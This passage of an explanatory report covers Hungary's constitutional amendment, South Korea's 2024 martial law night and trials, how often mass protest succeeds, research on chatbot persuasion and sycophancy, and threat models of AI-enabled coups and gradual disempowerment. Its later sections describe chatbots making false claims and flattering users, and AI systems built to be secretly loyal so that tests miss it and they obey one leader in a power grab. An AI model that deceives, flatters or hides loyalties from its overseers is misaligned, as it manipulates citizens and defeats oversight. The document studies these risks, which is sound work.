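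The amendment's provisions on the Constitutional Court could both strengthen the court and give Tisza more influence over it. The court regains its power to review budget laws, which Fidesz had taken away. But the judges must again retire at 70, which removes four of the 15, including the court's president, an Orbán ally. Human Rights Watch said the amendment resembled what Fidesz used to do with its own two-thirds majority. András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court whom Fidesz had forced out early, defended the amendment in Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*. He said a state under the rule of law could not use such measures, but that Orbán had captured Hungary's state and appointed people like Sulyok to keep his system alive after a defeat.

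Baka's argument is reasonable, but any new majority could use it against officials it disliked. Much depends on whether Tisza replaces Orbán's appointees with people who will sometimes rule against Tisza. The government has announced a wider constitutional reform with public consultation and a referendum, which would give voters more say than they had in 2011. The other parties hold 58 seats in parliament, nine fewer than they need to block a constitutional amendment.

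## South Korea, December 2024: resistance to martial law in one night

South Koreans defeated their president's attempt at military rule in about six hours, whereas Hungarian voters took sixteen years to remove Orbán. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative former prosecutor, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, the National Assembly. He lifted martial law before dawn and lost his office four months later.

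Yoon had faced an Assembly controlled by the opposition Democratic Party since he took office in 2022. Legislators had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials and were cutting his budget. He had vetoed three bills to investigate his wife, and his approval rating had fallen as low as 17%. Under the constitution, a president may declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but must lift it if a majority of all 300 legislators demands it.

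### The night by the hour

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on live television, citing "anti-state forces" |
| 22:48 | Special forces ask to fly helicopters through restricted airspace over Seoul, and the Capital Defense Command repeatedly refuses |
| About 22:50 | Opposition leader Lee Jae Myung, streaming live on his way to the Assembly, tells 70,000 viewers that the army must not rule; he also urges citizens to gather there |
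| 23:04 | Police have blocked every entrance; Lee, Speaker Woo Won-shik and others climb over the fence |
| 23:25 | The martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| 23:31 | The helicopters get permission to fly |
| 23:50 | Helicopters approach, and staff pile furniture against the doors |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the building |
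| 00:48 | The emergency session opens |
| About 00:50 | Yoon and his defence minister order commanders to break into the chamber and drag the legislators out |
| 01:02 | The legislators vote 190-0 to lift martial law |
| 01:11 | The soldiers begin to withdraw |
| 04:30 | Yoon's cabinet ends martial law |

The decree also outlawed rallies and strikes and let soldiers arrest people without a warrant. The court that later tried Yoon found that he had approved a squad to detain 14 prominent people, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-President Yoon found guilty of leading insurrection, sentenced to life* (2026). They included Lee, Woo and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party.

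### Legislators, staff, crowds and soldiers

Only the legislators could end martial law legally. They needed 151 votes and got 190, so they would have failed if the police had kept out 40 of those who voted. The opposition supplied 172 votes, enough on its own, and the other 18 came from Han Dong-hoon's faction of Yoon's People Power Party. The party's leader in the Assembly, Choo Kyung-ho, had told its members to meet at party headquarters, and most of them never reached the chamber.

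Aides gave the legislators time to vote by using barricades and fire extinguishers to hold off soldiers, who were in the building for 26 minutes before the vote. Outside, thousands of people helped legislators over the fence, argued with soldiers and filmed them. The crowd's own effect is hard to judge because many of the soldiers it faced already doubted their orders.

Most of these soldiers learned where they were going only once they were on their way. Some of those sent to the National Election Commission stopped at motorway rest areas, and others ate noodles at a convenience store after they arrived. The helicopters were delayed 43 minutes because the officers who controlled the airspace did not know what the flights were for. The delay was a result of routine procedure rather than defiance, but without it the troops could have landed while many legislators were still trying to get into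 the National Assembly.

Some senior officials refused outright. Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that he refused to help with the arrests. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said that he kept live ammunition from individual soldiers and ordered them not to enter the chamber. Kwak had reason to present himself well, but one of his brigade commanders confirmed the ammunition order. Kwak had still sent the troops, and in September 2026 a court gave him nine years in prison, the shortest of five commanders' sentences, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). His punishment gives future commanders a reason to refuse the first order, but less reason to refuse later ones if they have already obeyed it.

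La Boétie's remedy, that people stop serving the ruler, is dangerous for anyone who tries it alone. The soldiers in Seoul partly avoided this danger by acting slowly, which is much harder to punish than open refusal. But slowness is a check only while rulers need people to carry out their orders, and machines might remove that need.

The Constitutional Court found that the quick vote was possible only because the public resisted and soldiers and police did their duties passively, according to the translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). In January 2026 a Seoul judge credited the same groups, along with the politicians who rushed to vote, and said the coup's organisers deserved no credit for its short duration, as The Asia Business Daily's *Martial Law Ended Thanks to the Unarmed People* reports.

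A month later, other judges of the same court gave Yoon a lighter sentence than prosecutors wanted, partly because they saw signs of restraint in the use of force and thought the plan was not very elaborate. His order to drag the legislators out supports the first judge's view on restraint. But the planning was certainly poor, since he gave that order after the session had begun. A better-prepared president might have taken the chamber before announcing martial law.

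### Why people could act together so quickly

Yoon announced the abuse himself by declaring martial law on national television. Opposition politicians had warned since September that he was preparing to do this, and although his office had called the claim groundless, the warnings helped many people quickly understand what was happening. They also knew to go to the National Assembly, the only place where a vote could stop him.

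Older South Koreans remembered martial law. In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan extended it across the country, and soldiers killed well over a hundred people who resisted in the city of Gwangju. In 1987 huge protests forced the military-backed government to accept direct presidential elections. People who knew this history could expect others to protest too.

Phones strengthened that expectation. In 1980 the army had censored the newspapers and cut Gwangju's telephone lines, but in 2024 the networks kept working all night. Millions watched a clip of Ahn Gwi-ryeong, an opposition spokeswoman, grabbing a soldier's rifle and asking whether he was ashamed. The soldier walked away, so viewers learned that the troops were reluctant to shoot.

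These events gave South Koreans the unmistakable breach that Weingast's game requires. Orbán never gave Hungarians such a breach. He changed the courts and the media gradually, and no single change would have brought thousands of people to parliament at midnight.

A visible breach isn't enough by itself to make the public resist, since most Peruvians approved of Fujimori's equally open coup in 1992. Yoon, unlike Fujimori, was already unpopular and offered nothing in return for what he asked people to give up. The night is therefore strong evidence about coordination but weaker evidence about whether people would defend a legislature against a president they liked.

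### Removal and trials

The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party's legislators boycotted the vote. A week later, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated outside the Assembly as it impeached him by 204 votes to 85, four votes more than the required two-thirds majority. Some members of his party had changed their minds under this pressure.

On 3 January 2025 about 200 guards and soldiers at Yoon's residence stopped investigators from arresting him. When investigators returned on 15 January, few guards resisted, and he became the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested.

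The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April, after 111 days and 16 witnesses. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong) explains that removal required six votes and that only eight of the nine seats were filled, with two justices about to retire. All eight justices voted to remove him. They accepted that he might sincerely have thought the opposition was paralysing the government, and they criticised the opposition for refusing to compromise, but they found no emergency that could justify using the army.

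In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Prosecutors had sought the death penalty and did so again on appeal. The appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026)). Yoon's first conviction to become final came in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)).

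Among the other defendants, two police chiefs received prison sentences of 12 and 10 years, while Choo, who had sent his party's legislators to the wrong building, was acquitted at his first trial (한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*).

In November 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the 15-year sentence of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister. The justices called martial law unlawful but ruled 9-3 that prosecutors had not proved Han's intent when he helped convene the cabinet, according to WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. They left in place the findings about what he did after the declaration.

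The Democratic Party, by then in government, responded by pushing to impeach the chief justice. The Constitutional Court had earlier expressed concern that the party was using impeachment as a political weapon against Yoon's officials. Impeaching a judge over an unwelcome ruling would weaken one of the institutions that removed Yoon.

### The voters who believed Yoon

Yoon sent troops to the election commission because of claims, popular on right-wing YouTube channels, that fraud had decided the April 2024 parliamentary election. The commission's computer security had real weaknesses, but it fixed most of them before the vote and added a check of the ballots by hand. The intelligence service told the Assembly it had no evidence of rigging. Yoon may have believed the claims. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of his party who had become a rival, said Yoon kept bringing them up in private. If he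 did believe them, a false story helped mislead a head of state who could have asked his own intelligence service about it.

The claims also helped turn part of the public against Yoon's removal. In mid-December 2024, Gallup Korea found that 75% of people supported impeachment and 21% opposed it. By mid-January, support had fallen to 57%, opposition had risen to 36%, and Yoon's party had drawn level with the Democrats. Some of this change may have come from angry conservatives becoming more willing to answer pollsters. People could also oppose impeachment without believing in fraud, perhaps because they feared a Lee presidency. Still, Lee won the June 2025 election to replace Yoon, taking 49.4% of the vote to 41.2% for the candidate of Yoon's party.

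Early on 19 January 2025, a judge at the Seoul Western District Court approved Yoon's continued detention. Hundreds of his supporters had gathered there, and some broke in, smashed windows and searched the building for the judge. Police arrested dozens. YouTubers helped the crowd by streaming the attack live, using the same technology that had brought people out to defend the Assembly.

Some supporters agree on what Yoon did but call it a service to the country. They call the decree *gyemong-ryeong*, or "enlightenment order", a pun on the Korean for martial law. Financial News (2026) quotes a statement from Yoon's side claiming that young people now understood the decision. Six weeks of argument divided the public over an act that almost every party had condemned on the night.

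### How often mass protest succeeds

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled the best-known figures on mass protest in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and that a large and varied crowd makes soldiers, officials and businesses more likely to abandon the ruler.

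These rates probably overstate how often protest succeeds, because movements that the police crush at the start may never grow large enough to count as campaigns. They also don't apply directly to South Korea. Most of the campaigns faced a ruler or occupier who was already in control, whereas South Korea had an elected legislature, working courts and a president who had held emergency powers for less than three hours when the Assembly voted.

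Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed after at least 3.5% of the country's population took part at its peak. This became known as the "3.5% rule". It is unrelated to Graham and Svolik's 3.5-percentage-point estimate of lost votes.

In South Korea, 3.5% of the population would be about 1.8 million people. Even 5,000 people outside the Assembly on 3 December would have been only 0.01%. Crowd sizes are also often disputed. When South Koreans protested against an earlier president, Park Geun-hye, in December 2016, organisers counted 2.3 million people (4.5% of the population) on the largest day, while police counted 430,000 (0.8%).

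In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth warned against treating the figure as a law. Many campaigns succeeded with far fewer people, and two failed after passing the threshold, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. Large crowds may also partly result from success, since people join when a ruler already looks likely to fall. In Bahrain more than 6% of the population took part, but the security forces mostly stayed loyal. The monarchy had recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, as Plato's tyrant did, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help.

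Protest has also become less effective. In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth found that 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% did between 2010 and 2019. Only 8% of violent campaigns succeeded in the later period. The average nonviolent campaign shrank from 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

Chenoweth suggests that recent movements rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation. Governments have also learned to divide movements and track them online. Organisers can use social media to gather a crowd before it has leaders or a plan for the following month. This lack of preparation mattered less in Seoul, where the crowd finished its most urgent task in three hours and parties, unions and civic groups were ready to organise the protests that followed.

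## Conversational AI: persuasion and engagement

A chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each voter and answer objections, whereas the AI-generated videos that Fidesz used in 2026 showed every viewer the same thing. The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, which learn to write fluent replies from huge amounts of text. They could weaken the public's check on power by persuading people to support a ruler. They might also weaken it without arguing for anything, by flattering people or taking up time they would otherwise spend on news or with one another.

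### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting, for a median of 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to change their minds. They did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

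| Human persuaders | Number | Change in participants' views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours researching them. They could also win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then changed participants' views by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did in that experiment.

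The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds.

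The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, since whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false. Under Downs's theory of rational ignorance, a voter has no reason to check 37 claims.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, though giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is much easier than changing a vote.

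### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims with the help of another model and professional fact-checkers.

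Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This counts against the common fear that AI will win people over with messages tailored to their individual weaknesses.

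The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be false, compared with 16% in the average condition.

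The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, saying that lies are not more compelling than truth. A government could therefore spread falsehoods without ordering any, by choosing the chatbot that persuaded the most people.

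Before the 2024 presidential election, a companion study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

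The models were told to stick to the facts but made some false claims, and made more when arguing for right-leaning candidates. In Massachusetts, conversations about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than 10 points. This shift was larger than the one for candidates, which suggests that people are easier to persuade on an unfamiliar question than about a famous politician. If so, a ruler might gain more from using AI to win a referendum on how to appoint judges than to win an election.

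### How long the effects last

After a month, about a third of the effect in the *Nature* study remained. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In September 2026 Hackenburg's team recontacted the participants in its newer experiments. Among the 2,782 who rated their views again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

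A party can avoid this decay by starting conversations in the last week of a campaign. A ruler who wants lasting support would need to keep persuading people, and these experiments did not establish whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### From a conversation to a vote

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who gave the chatbot several minutes of attention. Those in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. A campaign first has to find people willing to talk. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

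Suppose 1% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and it persuades 5% of them to switch from the campaign's opponent. That moves 5 of every 10,000 votes and changes the gap between the two sides by 0.1 percentage points. This could decide a near tie, but Orbán lost by almost 15 points.

Even 5% may be too high, because changing an opinion is easier than changing a vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale from Trump to Harris will still vote for Trump. Party loyalty also led many of Graham and Svolik's respondents to disregard abuses they recognised, so a chatbot that exposes an abuse may not change votes either.

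Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side. If two parties use equally persuasive chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out. It would cancel out less in a country where the government has closed or bought most of the opposition's channels.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with online video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in a real campaign as in their survey, while an advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect. The typical expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would lower their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot's.

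### The case that the danger is overstated

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion. Their concern is not evidence that either will happen on a large scale.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. They argue that most people will continue to follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. The Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news illustrate the first point. Few people who ignore free news are likely to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot.

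Another sceptical argument is that political falsehoods were plentiful and easy to produce before chatbots existed. Anyone who wanted a story about a rigged election could find one, and most false posts attracted little notice. How much falsehood people take in depends mainly on their attention and on what they want to believe, so making falsehoods easier to produce should have little effect. Hungary's election supports this view, since Fidesz put AI-generated attacks on Magyar in front of almost everyone and still lost.

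Sceptics can also point out that false information is rarely the main reason a democracy fails. Germans in 1932 and Peruvians in 1992 were reacting to real crises, and Bermeo and Bartels would put most of the blame on political elites.

The sceptical argument that chatbots persuade no better than campaign advertisements has weakened as models have improved. In early 2025 Chen and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people about as well as real advertisements did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models available in August 2025 did better, raising support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so part of the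 difference may come from the extra time people spent on the subject.

The sceptics have a strong case about campaigns that have to attract voters to their own chatbots, but a weaker one about the owner of an assistant that people already use. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. Nyhan and colleagues themselves consider state control of AI development one of the more serious risks.

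### Flattery, companionship and attention

When AI companies train chatbots on users' ratings, the chatbots can learn to agree with users and praise them, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Plato's keeper learned in a similar way which sounds soothed his beast. Researchers call the chatbots' habit sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions.

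Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) warn in *Position* that sycophantic models amplify extreme views, citing research by Steve Rathje and colleagues. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje's team found that brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain. People preferred the flattering chatbot to one that disagreed with them, and thought it less biased.

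A flattering chatbot is of limited use to a ruler who wants everyone to agree with him, since it also tells his opponents they are right. It could help him indirectly by driving the two sides apart, because polarisation protects rule-breaking politicians in Graham and Svolik's model. Rathje's team did not test whether polarisation has this effect.

AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, could affect people's ability to coordinate more than their opinions. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had used one at least once. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less with other people. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that the chatbot caused their isolation.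 If chatbots do isolate people, the result would resemble the isolation Tocqueville feared.

Chatbots and AI summaries may also take readers away from news organisations. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Fewer visits mean less advertising income for the sites that provided the information. Readers might learn just as much from the summary, but news organisations need income to pay the reporters who watch city councils.

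None of these studies measured whether people who use flattering assistants or AI companions are slower to notice a ruler's abuses or less willing to punish them. The Pew study did not measure this for readers of AI summaries either. Results from the television studies in Italy and East Germany were too mixed to support a good guess.

### Who decides what the assistant says

Hackenburg's team argues in the 2026 study that when two rivals have equally good chatbots, the company that supplies them may hold the power. It can decide which positions its models will argue for and which they will refuse. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, the chatbots never refused to argue for the assigned position, so any refusals would have to come from their owners.

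Language models may influence voters without anyone intending it. Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with language models that had no instructions to persuade them. The models leaned towards the Democratic candidate, whose lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after the conversations.

Owners have also intervened directly. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Two months later, users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects, and xAI changed the chatbot's instructions again.

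Governments have more ways to influence chatbots. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, but a government can influence a company by being a large customer, as Hungary's government did with newspapers.

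A state can also influence foreign chatbots through the text they learn from. A researcher interviewed by SEE Check, a fact-checking network, said that a claim repeated often enough in the data "will become a fact". Hannah Waight and colleagues found that text used to train language models included Chinese state media, and that commercial models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

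Obvious bias may make an assistant less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at talking Americans out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Users who notice a slant can also switch to another assistant, unless the government has blocked the alternatives. This gives a ruler the same problem Montesinos had with television, because one popular, independent assistant could tell people what all the others left out.

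A slanted assistant is harder to catch than a slanted television channel. Everyone who watched Peru's Channel 4 saw the same bulletin, and a journalist could record it and complain. A chatbot gives each user a different answer in private. Outsiders can test it by asking the same questions many times, but they can't easily tell what it said to a particular voter.

### Chatbots that correct and inform

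Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it with evidence that addressed each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and other colleagues have since shown that chatbots can persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. A government could therefore use chatbots to spread a conspiracy theory, just as a charity could use them to correct one.

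When people ask the questions themselves, chatbots seem to inform them reasonably well. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiments, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned as much as people who searched the internet. This is encouraging for voters who ask about a ruler's conduct, though many will never ask. The experiments also don't show how well people would learn from a chatbot whose owner wanted to mislead them.

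Existing tools that match voters with parties depend on staff who collect each party's positions in advance. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (2026) describes using ordinary chatbots with web search instead, which could cover small contests and many languages. The paper acknowledges that models invent facts and have political biases, and the toolkit relies on carefully written instructions to limit both.

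Chatbots may also help people talk to one another. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages during arguments about a divisive political issue. When one person had the assistant, the partner thought the conversation went better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. This tolerance could help the public check power, because Weingast's two groups need to defend each other's rights while still disagreeing.

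In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented an AI that read the opinions of a small group and drafted a statement the whole group might accept. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Enríquez and colleagues think such tools could involve far more people than a citizens' assembly, which usually has 50 to 200 members.

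These group tools could help citizens coordinate in a way that a private chatbot can't. Someone who learns of an abuse from a chatbot doesn't know whether anyone else has heard about it, and the same was true of people who received leaflets in Dunning and colleagues' trials. Enríquez and colleagues describe discussion platforms that show participants how opinion is distributed, including how many others share a complaint. A government that fears protest therefore has more reason to close such a platform than to ban a private chatbot.

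## What happens if rulers need fewer people

The public has leverage because rulers depend on the people who obey them, as La Boétie and Hume saw. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers might reduce this dependence. No state has yet managed without human workers, so the historical evidence comes from rulers who needed their people somewhat more or less than others did.

### Oil, armies and strikes

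Governments funded by oil need less from taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, hand out money and pay for large security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might have been autocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over time, some back to 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments nationalised oil in the 1970s. Using the same data, they found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980.

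There is fairly good evidence that oil money has helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s, though researchers dispute the size of the effect. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and still is. If income from AI works the same way, it will do the most harm where people already have little control over their rulers.

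Mass armies should have the opposite effect, because a ruler who needs millions of soldiers has to keep them willing to fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued states that needed people's taxes and military service had to give them something in return. Britain is the usual example. About 40% of its men could not vote before the First World War, and in 1918 parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. Military service gave people a strong claim to the vote, but rulers could still refuse them an equal one. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 and still gave richer men's votes more weight until 1918. Adam Przeworski's 2009 study of many countries found that governments extended the vote to poorer men mainly when they feared unrest.

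Strikes show people's leverage most directly. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected votes for all men, and workers began a general strike. Within about a week parliament granted all men the vote, but gave extra votes to the wealthy and educated. A second general strike in 1902, for equal votes, failed. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers unusual power because miners and railwaymen could cut off a country's energy, whereas oil needs fewer workers and flows through pipelines. Strikers also lose leverage when employers can replace them, as in Germany in 1933. AI that does most jobs cheaply could make workers permanently replaceable.

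### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to soldiers and officials. The main argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse or hold back, as soldiers did in Seoul.
2. AI systems that could do these people's jobs might obey one leader and nobody else.
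3. A very small group, or even one person, could then take power without winning anyone over, and this could happen in an established democracy.

Suppose a plan needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. If machines replace all but three of them, it rises to 73%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but each person the plan no longer needs is one fewer who can stop it. Copies of a single AI model would probably all make the same choice, so a force made up of them would act more like one decision-maker than thousands.

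Davidson and his co-authors add two dangers that don't require a leader to replace anyone openly. The people who build an AI system could make it secretly loyal to themselves. Tests would miss this loyalty, and it would affect the system's behaviour only after a government had come to rely on it. A few people in a company or government could also have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or designing weapons, and use it to build up power before others could catch up.

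Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, though its account of why coups fail is better supported.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without anyone planning to take it. Economies and governments serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

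Firms that used cheaper AI workers would outcompete firms that didn't, and states would automate their armies and offices for fear of falling behind rival states. People would earn less, so they would spend less and pay less tax. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate people or respect their rights. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to work out what to enact and even what the law was.

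A public could lose leverage while keeping its rights. Suppose a government raises 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work and spending. If half of its citizens stop working and paying taxes, it loses 40. If AI companies come to provide 80 and citizens only 20, the government loses only 10 from the same protest.

Kulveit and colleagues expect many people to notice this happening but struggle to stop it, because any firm or country that held back alone would lose out to the others. This is Weingast's coordination problem on a larger scale. But their historical evidence is thin. They rely mainly on Tilly and on oil states, so the doubts about those comparisons apply to their argument too.

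### Why people might keep their leverage

If AI spreads to many rival companies, governments and private users, no small group would have sole use of the best systems, and a ruler's opponents could use AI to organise and to investigate him. This is a good reply to part of *AI-Enabled Coups*, but it doesn't answer *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which competition between many users of AI drives people out of work.

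The owners of AI also depend on other people. They need courts to protect their property, and they need chips, electricity, land and repairs, which governments or local communities can refuse them. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) doubts that law can restrain AI, because autonomous systems are not legal persons and sanctions do not deter them. But the companies that own the systems are legal persons, as he acknowledges, and a court can fine them or order them to switch a system off. These checks on owners would weaken if machines took over the physical work or if a ruler controlled the courts.

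People who neither work nor fight can still have power if they vote. Orbán, for example, gave pensioners extra payments before elections because he needed their votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* probably underrates this power. But it depends on the people who count the ballots and enforce the result, and AI might replace those people too.

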